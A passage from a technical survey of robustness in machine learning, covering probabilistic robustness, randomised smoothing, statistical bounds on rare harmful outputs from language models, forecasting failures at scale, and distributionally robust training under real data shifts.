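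Repetition can also change which of two models is better. Suppose model A fails on 1% of the changes to every input, while model B fails on every change to 1% of inputs and never on the rest:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average perturbed error | 1% | 1% |
| Inputs that fail on more than 1% of changes | 0% | 1% |
| Inputs with at least one failure in 100 random tries | 63% | 1% |
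| Worst-case error | 100% | 1% |

With a tolerance of ρ = 0.01, probabilistic robustness ranks model A first, although it is far worse when somebody can keep trying.

A stricter tolerance solves this problem if the number of random tries is limited. To keep the chance of any failure in 100 tries below 1%, a model needs a ρ of about 0.0001. But no practical tolerance is strict enough to protect against a directed search. In the earlier example, a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs made an error on fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ random changes, but an adversary who knew the weights could cause an error in one try.

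Protection against most perturbations is therefore too weak when an opponent can search for failures, or when people use a model so often that even very rare failures are unacceptable. It can be enough for sensor noise, especially if later inputs can correct an error. Suppose a camera takes five frames of a road sign and the model misreads each with probability 1%. If the errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about once in 100,000 signs. A dirty lens would affect all five frames in the same way, so the vote would help much less.

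### PRBench and the choice of denominator

Some evidence suggests that a developer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of protection. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, seven image datasets and ten network architectures. In most cases, adversarial training gave the best probabilistic robustness as well as the best accuracy under attack. Methods that train on random noise kept more clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. The researchers cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at probabilistic robustness.

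This seems to contradict Robey and colleagues, whose method beat adversarial training on that measure in 2022. Much of the disagreement comes from the denominator. PRBench counts only the images that a model classifies correctly without noise, so a model does not lose points for clean errors. Multiplying its score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that are right both without noise and on at least 99% of noisy copies. The last column below is this calculation, not a published PRBench result. The figures are for CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network and changes of up to about 0.03 per colour value:

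| Training method | Clean accuracy | PRBench score at ρ = 0.01 | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 94.85% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR (the 2022 method) | 89.91% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| Standard adversarial training (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| KL-PGD, a variant of adversarial training | 87.55% | 98.14% | 85.9% |

The order of the main methods reverses. Standard adversarial training is far ahead of noise training in the third column but seven points behind it in the last. Unlike some other adversarial methods, KL-PGD, which searches for the change that most alters the predicted probabilities, stays slightly ahead of ordinary training.

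Dividing the 2022 results by clean accuracy gives about 97.6% for adversarial training and 94.4% for probabilistically robust learning, so adversarial training would also have ranked first in that study under PRBench's definition. The denominator does not explain every difference between the two studies. The CVaR method was nine points better than noise augmentation in the 2022 table but is six points worse in PRBench. This is consistent with the weaker results that Bungert and colleagues obtained when they reran the method.

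Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because a model that keeps giving the same wrong label under noise is not robust in any meaningful sense. That is a good reason not to count these images as successes, but the 2022 measure already counted them as failures. Zhang and colleagues also quote other researchers' rule that a misclassified image should have a robustness of 0. Under that rule, the image would stay in the denominator with a score of 0, which gives the last column of the table. PRBench's score is useful for studying how noise changes a model's correct answers, but anyone who has to rely on the model for every image needs a share calculated over all images.

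The comparison also depends on how strong the noise is. The next table uses the same multiplication to estimate average accuracy under uniform noise, with no 99% threshold:

| Training method | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.08 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
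| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

The noise and adversarial methods all trained on changes of up to about 0.03, while ordinary training used only clean images. Adversarial training loses little accuracy as the noise grows, and KL-PGD is the most accurate of the five methods at a noise level of 0.12. Noise training is more accurate at lower noise levels, and Gaussian noise training works much better than uniform noise training at higher ones. A developer therefore has good reason to use adversarial training if they expect noise beyond the training range, but little reason if they know the noise will be mild.

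Neither kind of noise training protects against directed search. Under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, accuracy was 0% after uniform-noise training and 46% after standard adversarial training. Noise training took 3 seconds per pass through the data, the same as ordinary training. Adversarial training took 30 seconds. The CVaR method took 61 seconds, which is further evidence against the 2022 claim that it saves computation.

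The noise methods have a smaller gap between training and test scores than standard adversarial training. For noise of up to 0.03, the score for standard adversarial training was 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 4.8 points for uniform noise. This suggests that adversarial training has more to gain from additional data, but it does not show which method performs better on test images, which the other columns measure.

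### The least favourable noise distribution

All these scores assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the noise. In practice, a camera's noise may be stronger in dark regions, and motion blur depends on the speed of the object. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* replaces the single assumed distribution with a family F of possible ones. The score for an input x with correct label y is

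minimum over r in F of P[h(x+δ) = y], with δ drawn from r

Strictly, this is the greatest lower bound, since a minimum may not exist. Averaging over inputs gives a score for the whole model, and it always lies between worst-case accuracy and ordinary probabilistic robustness:

1. The minimum over a family can't exceed the value for any one member. The new score is therefore at most the ordinary score for any distribution in F.
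2. If a model is right under every allowed change to an input, it is right with probability 1 under every distribution in F. Both the worst-case score and the new score are then 1.
3. If some allowed change causes an error, the worst-case score is 0, and the new score cannot be lower.
4. Steps 2 and 3 cover every input, so averaging preserves the order.

If F contains distributions that always produce the same change, the new score equals worst-case accuracy, because that change can be a harmful one. Excluding these distributions makes little difference if F can still contain very narrow ones. A typical harmful change lies in a small region of other harmful changes, and a narrow enough distribution can fall almost entirely within that region. The score therefore adds information beyond worst-case accuracy only if the analyst has a good reason to limit how concentrated the noise can be.

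To estimate the score, the researchers keep the classifier fixed and train a small network to produce a noise distribution that causes as many errors as possible. The distribution is a mixture of several bell curves over coarse patterns, which the method enlarges to the size of the image and limits to the allowed range. An 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 gave these results:

| Largest change per colour value | Uniform noise | Learned noise | PGD attack |
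|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 91.0% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 76.3% | 0.1% |

At the largest limit, the score can be more than 20 points lower under other noise distributions than under uniform noise. The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, where the same kind of network scored 95.2% under uniform noise and 53.2% under learned noise. These scores count only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.7%, so the 76.3% score there amounts to about 67% of all images.

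The true minimum may be lower than the learned score, because training may fail to find the least favourable distribution, as it did in the study. At a limit of 16/255, the model made 84.2% of predictions correctly under noise that could depend on the input, but only 73.3% under noise with the same distribution for every input. The first family of distributions includes the second, so its true minimum is at most 73.3%. An analyst can use the method to show that an assumed distribution is too optimistic, but not to prove that a model is safe under unknown noise.

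### Turning a majority under noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses tolerance for random changes to protect against every smaller change. The system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and let p be the share of noisy copies that the underlying classifier labels correctly.

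If an adversary moves the original image by a distance R, the noisy copies follow the same bell-shaped distribution around a new centre. The old and new distributions overlap, which limits how far p can fall. It falls furthest when the wrong answers fill the region beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other region with the same initial probability gains more probability from the shift.

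Let z(p) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The flat boundary starts at a distance σ·z(p) from the image, and the adversary brings it closer by R. As long as some distance remains, more than half of the noisy copies are still right. The vote therefore cannot change for any movement shorter than

R = σ · z(p)

With σ = 0.25 and a 99% vote, z(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.58. The radius is 0.32 with a 90% vote and 0.77 with a 99.9% vote.

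For a colour image with 3,072 values, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 14. A 1% failure rate under this noise thus gives a guarantee against all changes of length up to about 0.58, one twenty-fourth of the noise's typical length. If an adversary changes every colour value equally, a length of 0.58 allows only about 2.7/255 per value, compared with the 8/255 that RobustBench, the usual benchmark, uses for CIFAR-10.

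The guarantee applies to the vote, so each certified prediction needs many runs of the classifier. The classifier must also be accurate on very grainy images, which usually reduces its accuracy on clean ones. A developer can also only estimate p. If the classifier is right on 990 of 1,000 noisy copies, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 97.6%, which reduces the radius to 0.49.

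Text has no direct equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, so certificates for language models use other kinds of randomness. *CluCERT* (2025) averages a model's predictions over versions of a text with randomly hidden words. It then calculates how much editing a given number of words could change a label's share of the predictions. In a two-class task, it certifies the label if the share stays above one half after subtracting this maximum change. For example, it would certify a label with a 90% share if the maximum change were 30 percentage points. The calculation includes a factor for how reliably the model recovers the meaning of the altered text, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that factor's value.

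### Rare failures in language models

A language model usually picks each word at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one later. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured what repetition does to five fairly small models. They used 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without any attempt to trick the model. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer:

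| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest word | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With only one answer per request, the last four models would have looked almost equally safe. Part of the increase could come from errors by the judge, another language model that decides which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to fail even for a perfect model. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge raised at most about two false alarms per 100,000 answers, at least for that model.

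Observing no failures proves less than one might expect. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard exact confidence interval for a proportion. If n independent answers contain no failure, the upper end of the interval is

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where 1−α is the confidence level. At 99% confidence, 10,000 harmless answers to a prompt rule out only failure probabilities above about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. Getting this limit down to one in a million takes 5.3 million harmless answers. The formula applies equally to images. PRBench drew 100 noisy copies of each image, and even a perfect record on all 100 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5%.

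The lower end of the interval is zero until a failure appears. Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower bound by computing the exact probability that a language model assigns to a response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). They search for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of the different ones they find. A harmful response of 20 tokens, each with probability one half, contributes about one in a million. If the first ten tokens are already harmful, the sum can include every continuation of them, and the contribution rises to about one in a thousand.

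The search need not be systematic, because missing some harmful responses only makes the sum smaller. If the judge labels the responses correctly, the sum is a lower bound with no sampling error. It can prove that a model is riskier than a developer claims, but not that a model is safe.

To estimate the probability itself, Angell and colleagues sample from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, and correct for the difference with importance weights. A harmful answer that the modified model produces 10,000 times as often as the original model does gets a weight of 1/10,000. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They may still be too low if the modified model rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original model can produce.

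The best estimator also depends on which errors are worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares methods for estimating how often random inputs make a particular token a small transformer's top prediction. A splitting method had the lowest bias and usually did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised more heavily. One such penalty assigns a loss of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. A team checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the more pessimistic method.

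### Rephrased prompts

Users also word the same request differently. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, with no attempt to defeat the safety training. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Phi-4's probability rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the most harmful of the 25 rewrites. Estimates close to zero from 1,000 samples are unreliable, so the exact ratio means little. Ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers much sooner.

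*Brittlebench* (2026) found that paraphrasing had little effect on most models' scores on its six benchmarks, while changes to individual words lowered scores consistently. The paraphrasing result is compatible with the previous finding, because a rise in failure probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would barely change an average score. That rise would still matter a great deal to a service with millions of users. A model's average accuracy on paraphrased questions is therefore poor evidence about its rare failures.

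Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose an upper bound on the risk for the worst rephrasing of a prompt:

worst risk ≤ original risk + L · (average shift − λ · entropy) + κ

The average shift measures how much the model's distribution of answers changes across rephrasings, and the entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its answer to the original prompt. L and λ are positive constants, and κ corrects for overconfidence. The motivation is sensible because a model whose answers depend on the wording should be uncertain about them.

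However, the inequality is false as stated. Suppose a model answers yes or no with equal probability, whatever the wording. Its risk is 0.5 for every phrasing, the average shift is 0, the entropy is 0.69 and κ is 0. With L = λ = 1, the claimed upper bound is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is negative and therefore below any possible risk, including the model's 0.5.

Using the average shift can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model is certain and right on the original prompt and on 99 of 100 rephrasings, but answers the last one at random. The average shift and the bound are both 0.005, but the worst risk is 0.5. The paper also measures risk against the model's own distribution of answers, so a model that is certain and wrong has a risk of zero.

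A simpler bound holds if the correct answer is the same for every phrasing. Rephrasing can then raise the probability of a wrong answer by at most the largest shift in the distribution of answers, measured by total variation distance (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of answers). Testing a sample of rephrasings can estimate the average shift but can't establish the largest. By Markov's inequality, if the average is 0.005, at most 5% of rephrasings have a shift above 0.1. A developer who doesn't search for the worst wording can therefore obtain a guarantee only for most rephrasings.

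### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A developer may be able to test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test prompt produces a given harmful behaviour. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the maximum in a larger set of prompts.

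The forecast relies on a result from extreme value theory, the study of maxima in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the negative logarithm of the highest probability should fall by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the highest probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the negative logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, two thirds of its value. The forecast is then 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, a probability of 1.7%.

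Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses other ways of giving the same information.

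Even if no single prompt is very risky, the total risk can be high. If prompt i has failure probability pᵢ and the model answers each prompt once, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 50,000 probability of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined probability from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

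All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers may adapt their requests to the model, and ordinary users may find new uses for it, either of which can change the distribution. A larger test set from the old distribution reduces sampling error but does not show how often the model will fail on the new one.

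## Does robustness carry over to real shifts in data?

Data shift in practice when hospitals replace their scanners, conservationists put camera traps in new forests, or incomes change between censuses. In principle, training a model against a chosen neighbourhood of distributions can protect it from such shifts, because a DRO bound holds for every distribution in the neighbourhood (for group DRO, every mixture of the listed groups), whatever caused the shift. The protection fails if the new distribution lies outside the neighbourhood, or if training lowers the worst-group loss only on the training sample.

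### Group DRO when the groups are known

The best evidence for carry-over comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They chose three tasks in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the right answer:

| Data set | Task | Misleading clue | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 56 waterbirds on land, out of 4,795 images |
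| CelebA | blond or dark hair | the person's gender | 1,387 blond men, out of 162,770 images |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | words such as "never", which are common in contradictions | 1,521 pairs with such a word where the second sentence follows, out of 206,175 |

They then fine-tuned a standard image network, ResNet50, and an early language model, BERT, with ERM and with group DRO. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group:

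| Data set | Regularisation | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong penalty on the weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong penalty on the weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

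With standard settings, both methods got at least 99% of the training examples right, even in the worst group. This leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve, and importance weights face the same difficulty in deep networks. The errors appear on new images, because a network can memorise 56 waterbirds on land without learning to recognise waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM in this situation. The results on CelebA and MultiNLI fit that conclusion, but on Waterbirds group DRO beat ERM by 17 points.

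A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, and the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM classified only 35.7% of the worst training group correctly, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation without group DRO lowered accuracy on the rare groups in both image sets. The penalties were 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default for CelebA. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average test accuracy by less than three points.

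Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the training loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training puts more weight on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

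A simpler method, which draws training examples from every group equally often, achieved much of the same improvement on images. After a wider search over settings, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Data set | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

The reported standard deviations are between 1 and 4 points, so group DRO's lead over equal sampling is clear only on MultiNLI. Equal sampling failed there because some groups are harder to fit than others, whereas group DRO adjusts to each group's loss. Group DRO added less than 5% to the running time.

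These experiments show that group DRO can protect known groups. They are weaker evidence about shifts that the researchers did not choose, because the test data contain the same groups as the training data. Sagawa and colleagues also needed a group label for every training example, and they selected settings by accuracy on the worst validation group. In supplementary experiments, group DRO still had high worst-group accuracy when the group definitions were imperfect.

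### Why reweighting single examples may change nothing

A developer who cannot list the groups might let the adversary reweight individual examples instead. As an earlier example showed, minimising CVaR with the 0-or-1 loss usually selects the same classifier as ERM. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved the same for neighbourhoods that limit an f-divergence, one of a family of distances between distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

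The reason is that the 0-or-1 loss gives the adversary only two kinds of example to work with, errors and correct predictions. Concentrating weight on a few of the errors uses up more of the allowed distance without doing more harm, so the best attack raises the weight of every error by the same factor. The worst-case risk then depends only on the ordinary error rate R. For the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between each weight and 1, it is

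R + √(δR(1−R))

where δ is the allowed distance, as long as this does not exceed 1. With δ = 0.25, an error rate of 4% becomes 13.8% and an error rate of 5% becomes 15.9%. The classifier with the lower error rate always has the lower worst-case risk too, until the worst-case risk reaches 1 and no longer distinguishes between classifiers.

Training normally uses a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, which does distinguish between errors, but Hu and colleagues show that this may not help. The adversary's weight on an example depends only on its loss, so multiplying the gradient by that weight gives the gradient of another, steeper loss. DRO training can therefore settle only at points where ERM with the steeper loss can also settle. Under mild conditions, the target is still the best classifier for the training distribution, but the steeper loss is more sensitive to outliers. If the developer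 knew the distribution exactly and could use any classifier, DRO with the usual classification losses would have a solution that makes the same decisions as the best ordinary classifier.

With limited data and a limited class of models, the steeper loss can still lead to a different classifier, but the method does not tailor that classifier to the shift that will occur. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting the adversary with assumptions about the shift. Group DRO does this by requiring the adversary to give all predictions in a group the same weight, whether correct or incorrect, so two classifiers with the same overall error rate can have different worst-case risks.

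Large networks face a second obstacle, even with a well-chosen loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analysed methods that give each example a weight and may change the weights during training, including importance weighting and most versions of DRO. Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more input features than examples:

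1. Each training step changes the model by a weighted sum of the training inputs. The weights on the examples affect the size of each input's contribution, but they cannot add a new direction.
2. If the training inputs are linearly independent, only one model that training can reach in this way fits every example exactly.
3. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore ends at that model.

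Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) with the answer 2 and (0, 1, 0) with the answer 3, and the model starts at zero. Training ends at the coefficients (2, 3, 0). Giving the second example ten times the weight makes the second coefficient converge faster, but the final model is the same.

Zhai and colleagues checked the result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all ended with the same coefficients. They also proved that the predictions of neural networks trained with and without weights become arbitrarily close as the width grows. A penalty on the coefficients changes this only if it visibly worsens the fit to the training data. If the regularised training loss falls below ε, the penalised model's predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most an amount of order √ε. This explains why Sagawa and colleagues needed such strong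 penalties.

The theorems assume a linear or very wide network and training without early stopping. Early stopping did make group DRO effective in the experiments above. But Zhai and colleagues point to broader comparisons on real shifts, including WILDS, in which reweighting methods usually failed to beat ERM even with early stopping. *Robust Learning*, a set of university lecture notes by Wong (2022), teaches that ERM can outperform group DRO, CVaR and several other methods when the comparison is fair.

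### From altered images to new photographs

Adversarial training and noise augmentation change the final model, so these objections do not apply to them, but whether they help with new photographs has to be tested. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some test sets contained images altered artificially, for example by noise or adversarial attacks. Others contained unmodified photographs from new sources. One of these was ImageNetV2, which was built by carefully repeating the process that produced the original test set.

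More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, so it is hard to tell whether a robustness method has helped. Taori and colleagues therefore used ordinary models to fit a curve that predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on the old one. A model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the new set minus this prediction. For example, if ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the old set typically get 68% on the new one, a model that gets 80% on the old set and 71% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 points.

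Effective robustness on altered images was a poor predictor of effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The correlation was weak for image corruptions such as noise and blur (0.24) and near zero for adversarial attacks (−0.05).

Robustness did carry over where the shift resembled the changes used in training. One test took short runs of video frames that people see as nearly identical and scored each model on its worst frame. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on another. Although their accuracy fell less, ResNet50 models with robustness training started lower and were still less accurate on the worst frames than the same network without it, by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

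A more encouraging exception is ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without the robustness training. This result shows that adversarial training can help with natural shifts, but one model on one data set cannot support a general rule. The study included no DRO models, because Taori and colleagues knew of none trained on ImageNet.

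### How closely new accuracy follows old accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 trained models and several kinds of task. They converted each accuracy to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, accuracies on the old and new data often lay almost exactly on a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line explained, was 0.997 for a new version of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, settings, training time or number of training examples only moved models along the line.

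Their theoretical explanation uses two Gaussian classes in many dimensions. Suppose a shift moves the two centres to 0.7 times their original distance from the origin, and also moves them in a random direction. A linear classifier with an accuracy of 2 on the converted scale then falls to about 1.4, or from 97.7% to 91.9%, and one at 1 falls to 0.7, or from 84.1% to 75.8%. The random movement hardly affects accuracy, just as random noise hardly affected the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs. If an adversary who knows the weights chooses the direction instead, the accuracies before and after the shift no longer follow a straight line. In this model, a natural shift resembles a random perturbation more than an attack, which fits the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found.

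The linear pattern did not hold for every shift. In a set of tissue images from different hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on images from the old hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on images from a new one. Differences in staining and imaging caused much of the shift. The pattern was also weak for CIFAR-10 images with independent noise on every pixel (R² = 0.44). R² rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues matched the noise's correlations between pixels to those in the photographs.

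In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found conditions under which better accuracy on old data goes with worse accuracy on new data. Wrong labels in the training data, combined with many nuisance features that are irrelevant to the true answer, can be enough. A model can use the nuisance features to fit the wrong labels. This may do little harm while those features keep their usual distribution, but it can cause many errors when the distribution shifts. The straight-line relation between accuracy on old and new data is therefore common but not guaranteed, and a developer should check whether it holds.

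### When the same input has a different answer

Most of the image shifts above are covariate shifts, since the correct label for a photograph of a heron is the same in any country. Tables of data about people often omit something that affects the answer, so they are also prone to concept shift, where the same recorded input has a different answer in a new place. For example, two patients with identical records may have different risks of disease if one smokes and the records do not mention it. If smoking is more common in another city, the relationship between the records and the disease changes.

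Training against small changes to the inputs does not prepare a model for a change in how outcomes depend on those inputs. Suppose 70% of people in California with a certain education, occupation and working week earn more than $50,000, but only 30% of people in Puerto Rico with the same record do. An adversary who adds an hour to someone's recorded working week does not change their income. The best prediction for people with this record in the perturbed Californian data is therefore still more than $50,000, which is wrong for 70% of people with the same record in Puerto Rico.

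An adversary can reproduce the change by multiplying each high earner's weight by 0.43 and everyone else's by 2.33. But a neighbourhood large enough to contain Puerto Rico also contains California. Always predicting high income, or always predicting the opposite, is right for only 30% of these people in one of the two places, and a random guess guarantees only 50%. The DRO bound is valid, but no classifier that uses only these inputs can do well in both places.

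*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such changes are in census and traffic data. It used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), which compares the two places on inputs that are reasonably common in both. Suppose a model's error is 18% in the old place, 19% on the shared inputs with the old place's answers, 27% on the same inputs with the new place's answers, and 28% in the new place. The error rises by 10 points in total, and 8 of those points come from the changed relationship between inputs and answers.

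Of 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relationship accounted for over half of the fall in 87%. Liu and colleagues also trained 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, and tested how well old accuracy predicted new accuracy in seven cases:

| Task and shift | Accuracy lost | Share from a changed relationship | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
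| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
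| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row shows an artificial shift that Liu and colleagues built by changing the mix of ages within California. Old accuracy predicts new accuracy fairly well in the last two rows and much less well in the first five. The share does not determine R², since the taxi data have the largest share but not the lowest R².

The DRO methods were competitive in three of the seven cases and fell behind in the others, and their results depended heavily on the settings. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DRO because Liu and colleagues built the DRO methods on neural networks and most of the alternatives on XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and tends to do better on tabular data. But XGBoost and similar methods lost about as much accuracy as the rest when tested on data from a new place, and they did better there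 mainly because they started from a higher accuracy.

Information about the new place made a larger difference. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings using data from Puerto Rico instead of California, the accuracy of the DRO methods improved markedly. To find the kinds of people whose incomes the Californian data predicted badly, they also trained one model on each place and fitted a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. The tree picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 labelled examples from this group to the training data helped more than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico.

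This result suggested that language might be the missing variable, since many of those jobs depend on communication and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency from the census, and the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of what looked like a changed relationship between inputs and outcome was therefore a change in an input missing from the table. Adding the same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a developer has to find out what differs in each new place.

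Liu and colleagues' August 2025 revision covers 172 real shifts and 45 methods. They again found that changed relationships dominate and that DRO does no better than ordinary training.

### Pretrained models and the position now

In the analysis by Zhai and colleagues, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, but not on the weights given to the examples. A developer could therefore improve the model by collecting more varied data or by starting from a network already trained on a broad collection.

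In early tests on images by Taori and colleagues, more varied training data was the only method that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNetV2 were small. The accuracy of one model trained with an extra 300 million images fell 7.5 points there, compared with the 8.6 expected from the curve for ordinary models. Another model trained on the same collection had no advantage. Training on fewer images or fewer classes from the standard collection lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the variety of the data probably matters more than the amount.

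Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy on both old and new data. After fine-tuning, the pretrained models stayed on the usual line relating the two accuracies for satellite images and the new version of CIFAR-10, but followed a different line for wildlife photographs from new camera traps. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet contains photographs of objects from many angles, which would help with unfamiliar camera positions but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

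Fine-tuning may remove some of the benefit. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy on the new version than the usual line predicts. They still lost some accuracy, so part of the drop came from harder images rather than over-reliance on the old data.

These image results come from models far weaker than current ones, so they are not a reliable basis for predicting how much accuracy a model from 2026 will lose. The theorems still hold, but their assumptions fit only some current training. A language model trained on most of its pretraining text only once does not fit every example exactly, so the result on reweighting does not apply to it. Fine-tuning for many passes over a small data set is closer to the theorem's conditions. BERT, for instance, reached a training accuracy of 99.9% on MultiNLI.

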